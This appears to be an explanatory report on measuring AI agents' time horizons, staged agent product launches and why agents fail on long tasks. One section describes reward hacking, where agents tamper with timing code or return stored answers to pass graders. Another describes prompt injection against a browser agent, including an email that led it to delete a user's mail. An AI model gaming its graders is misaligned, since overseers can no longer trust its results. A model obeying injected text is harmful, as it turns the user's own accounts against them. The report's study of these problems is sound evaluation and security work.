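The new tasks lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, making the trend steeper. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the original ones.

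| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The starting date makes more difference than the change of tasks. With the same data, someone projecting a year ahead could justify anything from a fourfold to a seventeenfold increase. The shorter periods are more relevant if progress has really sped up, but they contain fewer models, so chance affects them more.

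METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with the new software, and o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR took this as evidence that the models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the instructions. On the enlarged set of tasks, the difference almost disappeared, and o3's estimated horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

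### When the models outgrew the tasks

Progress in early 2026 surprised even people who followed the measure closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of its horizon, corrected in early March, was about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January forecast much too conservative.

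Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tasks could hardly distinguish between models that good. Cotra reported that the set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually completes. None of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 failed so few of the longest tasks that the shape of that part of the curve of success rate against task length depended on how the model had done on much shorter ones.

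Metavert lists METR's estimates for the leading models of the period, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
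| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranges in the table overlap too much to tell which of the first four models was best. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. If a developer had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours, these measurements would have left it uncertain for all five models whether the requirement applied.

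When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The model's measurement of 17.4 hours therefore shows that it had reached the top of METR's reliable range, but gives little indication of how far beyond that it could go. METR then had no estimates for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the best models.

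Longer tasks were the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. If METR timed three people on a 40-hour task and paid each $100 an hour, that one data point would cost $12,000, and some of the three might fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* noted that even the incomplete set of human times in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect. The commenter expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length and the results to become less meaningful, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained. Someone doing them has to ask colleagues questions, wait for replies or adapt to changing plans, so a test without these demands does not measure the same job.

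METR published its longer tasks on 20 November 2026. They include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The accompanying update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The earlier chart had shown the horizon doubling about every four months, in line with METR's estimate of 131 days.

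### How much the curve matters

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models.

The correction led METR to test how much other reasonable choices would change the results. In one experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this was better than the model's real performance, its 50% horizon on the standard curve fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

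This happens because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it fit much worse. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, and it falls below 80% sooner and reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the best fit can be a steep curve that matches the longer tasks better.

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and simple moving averages. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between methods and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of other models generally varied less. METR also tested how well the curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Estimating a separate slope for each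 model apparently adds more noise than information, so small differences between models in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may not be meaningful.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks. Leaving out those 34 changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.6 solved nearly every time and Opus 4.5 had often failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also seemed especially good at the kind of optimisation the RE-Bench problems require. METR concluded that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a result.

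*How to game the METR plot* had already objected to drawing conclusions about individual models, or about when human-level AI will arrive, from what it counted as only 14 tasks. Its example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures pulled the whole curve down. A model's horizon may therefore not match its actual results on tasks near that length. Fitting the curve to all the tasks isn't a mistake in itself, since a method that used only the nearest tasks would be even more sensitive to chance.

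METR answers most of this criticism by saying that reasonable alternative methods give results within the ranges it already publishes, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the statistics do. This defends the ranges well, but it is a weaker defence of the single figures that people usually quote. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so its choice of method is more likely to have made those figures too high than too low.

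### An uneven scale

METR's formula assumes that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whatever its original length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The analysis let the data determine the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes.

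Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A slight improvement could move a model through the easier range quickly. Leading models were in that range in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour, so the unevenness may account for some of the fast growth METR measured from 2023 on.

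It is less likely to explain the growth that followed. The best measured horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours in early 2026, or three and a half doublings in a year. All of that growth took place above the flat part. The revised estimates predicted results better than METR's did. Fithian does not recommend abandoning the measure, but suggests publishing horizons alongside plots of how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially as researchers add longer tasks. METR's November update has an appendix of diagnostics for its time horizons.

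### How long people really take

METR's formula also treats the time a task takes a person as exact, though it may come from a single attempt or a guess. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of its best estimate of a task's true length. About 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four, so a task listed at eight hours could really take two.

Random errors of this kind don't simply cancel out, because some of the tasks listed as longest are there only because their estimates were too high. A model that completes one of them gets credit for a longer task than it did. METR tried two ways of measuring the effect. First it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by a modest 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours.

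The second method estimates what the results would be without errors in the human times. METR added random noise to those times, measured how the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The projection is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

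Other errors work in the opposite direction. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR's average leaves out people who failed. Suppose ten people try a task, and only the two best finish it, in three hours each. METR would list it as a three-hour task, although most professionals couldn't do it in that time or perhaps at all. An agent that completed it would get too little credit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking the failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. METR estimated that correcting for random errors would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by about as much, so the two corrections could largely cancel out for that model.

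When ErnestScribbler also recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included, the ranges around the horizons became 14% wider. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every listed time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same.

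The doubling time would change if the size of the error varied with task length. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. Its times for long tasks would then be too short compared with its times for short ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the additional data needed to test this.

### Passes that agents did not earn

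Because programs grade METR's tasks, an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to make a program run faster might change the code that measures the time, or store the expected answers and return them instead of calculating them. A person can do the same, but a contractor who has agreed to solve the problem has less reason to try.

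Hacking is more of a problem in long tasks because the agent has more time to examine its surroundings and find the grader, and the longer record of what it did makes a hack harder to spot. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change the score. In the January revision, METR also rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to hack.

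These checks can only correct the hacks that someone notices, and a few missed ones could matter a lot. Passes on a handful of long RE-Bench tasks added hours to Opus 4.6's horizon. METR judged those passes genuine, but the same number of undetected hacks would have had the same effect. Counting a hacked pass as a fail may also understate a model's ability, because a model that chose a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly.

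### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR times people who are new to the task. They don't know the code, its history or the reasons for earlier decisions, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained a program for years might need 20 minutes to fix a bug that takes a newcomer two hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have an even chance of fixing it, but would save the maintainer only 20 minutes. METR acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who already knew the project.

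METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they don't involve negotiating with a client or guessing what a manager wants. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of using an automatic test. A code change can pass every test and still be badly written, undocumented or impossible to maintain. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a job, or even eight hours of a professional's normal work.

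METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of a few minutes on other tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for automatic grading biases benchmarks towards well-defined tasks. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work imply much shorter horizons than projections from METR's chart. Most of Naam's comparisons use projections that other people made by converting scores from a different index into METR's units, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The comparisons are a stronger argument against extending the chart to real research than against METR's measurements on its own tasks.

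METR accepts much of this criticism, and its November update included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse than on coding.

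## Agent products launched in stages, 2025 to 2026

When METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025, OpenAI was already selling two agents to its subscribers. The table lists five agent products that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in 2025 and 2026. Each went first to a limited group, usually the customers who paid the most.

| Product | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025: Pro subscribers in the US | 17 July 2025: Plus and Team, as part of ChatGPT agent |
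| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025: Pro | 25 February 2025: Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025: Pro, Plus and Team | Enterprise and education customers planned for the following weeks |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | 24 November 2025: all Max. 18 December 2025: Pro, Team and Enterprise |
| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026: Pro and Business Premium | 2 December 2026: Plus, and users in Europe |

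OpenAI's Plus plan costs $20 a month. Its Pro plan cost $200 in 2025 and started at $100 by late 2026. Max is Anthropic's most expensive plan for individuals.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers for errands such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the company was "starting small" to keep the rollout safe and to learn from users. It planned to expand to cheaper plans once it was confident in the agent's safety and usability at scale, but it didn't say what level of either would be enough. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with the 22.0% Claude had reached three months earlier. Users therefore had to watch for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

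Most of the safeguards kept the user involved. Operator asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email. When a site needed a password or payment details, Operator handed over control and took no screenshots while the user typed. On email and financial sites, the user had to supervise it closely. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, such as bank transactions and decisions on job applications. A second model watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the work.

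Deep research reads web pages for tens of minutes and writes a report. A bad report can mislead its reader, but the agent doesn't place orders or send emails, so the user has less to approve. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Deep research System Card* that readers can catch most invented claims by checking the references, but can't easily notice what the agent missed. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI restricted the feature to paying users because it was "very compute intensive". Plus subscribers got it 23 days after launch, with a limit of ten queries a month. OpenAI also raised the Pro limit from 100 to 120, according to Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users*.

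In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run commands in a terminal and read connected sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI kept Operator's controls and added others, partly because more people would use the agent and partly because of the terminal. Plus subscribers waited almost six months and then received a more powerful product than the one Pro subscribers had tried. OpenAI could use the Pro trial to learn how people used a browser agent, but not to test the terminal.

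### Claude for Chrome, a launch with published test results

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic later called Claude in Chrome, works inside the user's browser. This creates a serious risk of prompt injection, in which someone puts text in a web page or email to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. If the agent can read the user's email, it can also be tricked into deleting or forwarding it.

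Anthropic tested its Chrome extension on 123 attacks from 29 scenarios before releasing it, according to *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%.

These figures are rough. If Anthropic ran each attack once, the results are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 18%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic did not give the number of attempts. A rate of 35.7% requires at least 14 attempts, and no successes in 14 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

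Anthropic ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for approval less often. In the normal mode, Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, which gave the user a chance to stop an attack. Users could also choose which sites Claude could access. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content and pirated material, and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions.

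Roughly one attack in nine still succeeded, so Anthropic let in only 1,000 Max subscribers from a waiting list. It asked for people who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose computers held nothing critical or sensitive. It argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. It wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

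In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. But two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". OpenAI's chief information security officer has also called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a statement Willison quoted.

In November Anthropic tested the extension again with a program that tries and combines known attack techniques. The program got 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

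| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards had halved the success rate of the original 123 attacks, but they cut the new program's success rate by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and a twentieth for Opus 4.5. This is likely because the program could keep trying until something got through, which a fixed list of attacks cannot do. Improving the safeguards lowered the rate more than changing the model would have: the improved safeguards brought Sonnet 4 down from 10.7% to 2.0%, while switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards would have brought the rate down only to 7.6%.

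Anthropic said these improvements informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers. It hadn't set a pass mark in advance, so outsiders could see that the rate had fallen, but not whether it had fallen enough to meet Anthropic's own standard. The figures also come from Anthropic's tests, not from attacks the first 1,000 users encountered. Real attackers may do better than the program, because Anthropic finds that human security researchers consistently discover more creative attacks than automated systems.

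OpenAI has also automated its attack testing. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them.

### What a 1.4% rate means over hundreds of tasks

The success rates are per attack, not per task, and most web pages contain no attack. If a share *q* of tasks meets one attack each, and each attack succeeds with probability *a*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tasks is

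1 − (1 − *qa*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a user who gives the agent 300 tasks. It uses the November results for Sonnet 4 with the August safeguards and for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for *q*, so the values in the first column are assumptions.

| Tasks that meet an attack | Chance of at least one success at 10.7% | At 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.4% |
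| 1 in 100 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 34% |
| All | Almost 100% | 99% |

A rate of 1.4% may be a small risk for someone who mostly uses a few trusted sites, but not for someone whose agent reads every email from strangers. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". The harm also depends on what the agent can reach, since a hijacked agent with access only to a recipe site can do little.

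The total harm also depends on the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people each assign 300 tasks and one task in 100 meets an attack. At a 10.7% success rate, about 321 attacks would succeed. At 1.4%, about 42 would, but the total would return to 321 if the group grew to about 7,600 people. An agent used by millions is also a more rewarding target, so *q* may rise as access widens. To keep the total harm steady, a developer has to reduce the success rate at least as fast as it adds users.

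### Thresholds and precaution

Prompt injection mainly harms the agent's user, whereas developers' safety frameworks mostly address harm to large numbers of people. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and defines a threshold for each. The developer tests a new model against those thresholds before release. If the model reaches one, the framework requires particular safeguards before customers can use the model. The developer then reports the tests, its decision and the safeguards in a system card.

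Developers can seldom be sure from tests whether a model has reached a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Researchers can check how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, but they can't safely let novices try to make a weapon with its help. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether their models had reached the relevant threshold.

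In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Its framework required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule out the possibility, which it had done for earlier models. It added classifiers to block help with such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights. It released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the lower standard.

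OpenAI made a similar decision in July, treating ChatGPT agent as High despite having no definitive evidence that it met that threshold. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating.

Both companies in effect responded to uncertainty about the danger by adding safeguards instead of waiting for proof. As a result, biologists with legitimate questions get more refusals, possibly because of a danger that the model doesn't pose. But if a developer waits for proof, it may come only when someone carries out an attack with the model's help. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

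Outsiders can check only some of the safeguards. Anyone with an account can test whether ChatGPT agent refuses a request, but not whether OpenAI protects the model's weights from theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card by the operator of a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, called OpenAI's security standard vague. It argued that outsiders would find it almost impossible to disprove a claim that OpenAI had met the standard.

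The same review complained that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy, apparently the main ability that would trigger its safeguards against a model acting on unwanted goals. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, does list tests under autonomy, including SWE-bench Verified, PaperBench (which asks agents to reproduce AI research) and a set of code changes from OpenAI's own work. The complaint still has some merit, because those tests measure whether an agent can do technical work and are much weaker evidence of whether it could pursue a goal of its own against people trying to stop it.

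Both products reached ordinary customers despite their ratings. Opus 4 went to paying subscribers and outside developers the day it was announced, and ChatGPT agent went straight to Plus subscribers. In both cases the rating determined which safeguards the developer applied, not how many people got access first. In 2026, however, developers limited some cybersecurity abilities to vetted users.

### Dots, from $100 to $20

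In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own cloud computer and access to the accounts the user connects. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot that a user could ask to watch an internet bill. It would flag a price rise and look for a better deal.

Supervising a dot as closely as Operator required would defeat its purpose. Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that dots instead need the user's approval for riskier steps, for example to install a program, erase data for good or change a password. Each user can also write rules about what a dot may do and when it must ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that the company runs a separate check before a dot acts. The user's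 protection therefore depends less on watching the screen and more on whether the rules cover the right actions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started with Pro subscribers because the feature needed a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In early November, Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, said wider access would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra, which had run everything at first (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

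By 20 November, OpenAI was testing Dots with selected Plus subscribers, according to *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026). The same month, it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on its harder tests of everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries. On 2 December, it opened Dots to all Plus subscribers at no extra charge. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters its work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and capable. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not include an attack success rate in its explanation.

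A new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work. In the US, Plus subscribers can now let a dot make purchases through Wallet, but must approve them. Dots can also now sign in to websites through a password manager, whereas with Operator, users had to enter every login themselves.

### Telling safety, computing capacity and price apart

A developer may limit a product's initial release because the product is not yet safe enough, because the developer lacks the computers to serve everyone, or because people will pay more for early access. Developers often give the first two reasons together in announcements and seldom mention the third. The limits a developer sets, and the changes it makes before lifting them, are better evidence of its reasons than what it says.

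The release of Claude for Chrome shows the clearest signs of a safety motive. Anthropic limited the test to a fixed number of users, told people with sensitive setups not to apply, and blocked risky categories of sites. Before widening access, it improved the safeguards and published new attack rates. But it drew the initial testers only from its most expensive plan. Safety doesn't explain that restriction, because paying more doesn't make someone harder to attack.

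When a company limits how much each person can use a product, rather than who can use it, the usual reason is scarce computing capacity. OpenAI set monthly limits on deep research queries, and BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Deep Research With ChatGPT Plus* quotes its explanation that longer research needed more computing power. Letting one person make 120 queries and another only ten would make little sense as a safety measure. The sequence of events with Dots is also good evidence of scarce capacity. OpenAI named efficiency as the obstacle, moved work to cheaper models and then admitted Plus subscribers. Elon Musk's SpaceX had the same problem after launching its assistant, Grok Bot. Forlini reports that the company appeared to cut the assistant's computing power, which made existing users reach their limits faster.

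Price is harder to separate from capacity because charging more is one way to ration a scarce service. ChatGPT agent's message quotas were proportional to price. Pro subscribers got 400 messages for $200 and Plus subscribers got 40 for $20, which is 50 cents a message on either plan if a subscriber used only the agent. OpenAI also planned to sell extra messages, according to The Decoder. A company worried mainly about the agent's behaviour would have no reason to sell more use of it to anyone willing to pay.

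When OpenAI launched Dots, it introduced a $500 monthly plan and reduced the usage included in its $200 plan. Forlini interpreted this as a push towards the more expensive plan. OpenAI also planned to charge for additional dots. But it added Dots to the Plus plan at no extra charge once they became cheaper to run, so the two-month delay was probably due more to capacity than to price. OpenAI also had a reason to move quickly because Meta's rival assistant, Muse, was already popular.

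OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of the Dots launch. Ortiz attributes the delay to regulatory approvals.

OpenAI's motive for releasing Operator in stages is the hardest to judge. The company cited safety and built safeguards to match, but it gave access first to its highest-paying customers and published no measure of what it learned from them. The half-year wait could equally reflect a careful trial, a shortage of computing power, or a plan to make the $200 subscription more attractive.

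## Why agents fail on long tasks

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and there are two main explanations. A longer task may give an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, or the agent's earlier work may make later steps harder, for example by filling the context window or leaving faults in the code. Developers need to make agents more accurate at each step if ordinary mistakes are the main problem. If earlier work is making later steps harder, they may also get better results from the same model by repairing that work or clearing the context window.

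### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), which halves each time the task gets longer by *h*. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

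This is the independent-steps calculation applied to human time. It predicts the same chance of success whether an hour's work counts as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. It also implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR measured smaller ratios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models' 80% horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. For the best public models of early 2026, the ratio was about an eighth.

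A small ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means that agents do worse than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones. Ord dropped the constant-hazard view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve in which the hazard is constant if a parameter *k* is 1 and falls during a task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most agents, which would make the 80% horizon about 15% of the 50% horizon. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

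### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a test and 16 hours on the other half, which are easier per minute. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours, so the 80% length is about 22% of the 50% length. The harder tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At long lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the overall success rate falls more slowly.

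Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it holds for any curve of the kind METR uses whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works. The small ratios therefore suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, but they can't show whether an agent's work gets harder or easier as it goes on.

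The curve doesn't even show that tasks consist of steps. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of *h*. This model fits the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

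Errors in the human times probably make the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons look smaller than it is. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for them might lower 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. That would raise a ratio of 12.5% to about 21%, but METR could not rule out much smaller or larger corrections.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstates the 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it doesn't model differences in task difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that METR's curve should already reflect those differences. The reply is convincing, since METR fits the curve to results from easy and hard tasks together.

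### The same steps inside a longer task

A direct test is to give a model the same steps twice, once as a whole task and once as the beginning of a longer one. Zhao did this with chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies its last result by the next number in the first list, then adds the next number in the second. Each 24-step problem is identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version.

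Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted the short and long versions of 100 problems eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. More chances for error can't explain this difference, because both figures count the same 24 steps.

In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but still asked for only 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered its success rate by 11.5 percentage points, although they added just 144 tokens to the prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

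Zhao also asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value. Its error rate returned to the level of a short task. The restart shortened the lists and also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so it isn't clear which change helped. These were also small models doing sums without tools, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for a leading agent working on a program.

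### Lengthening tasks by degrees

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages to see where agents fail. Their tests, called HORIZON, covered websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Success fell sharply in all four settings, but at different task lengths. In the robot test, the model had to arrange three coloured cubes using four commands, such as moving a gripper and closing it.

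Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks. In one, an agent follows a chain of hidden links, calling a tool at each link to find the next one. The other three involve keeping account balances, tracking a changing variable and editing a short string. The table shows success rates in the robot test and in the chain test, which used chains of 2, 4, 8 or 16 links.

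| Test and model | Shortest task | Second length | Third length | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Robot arms, Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| Chain, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
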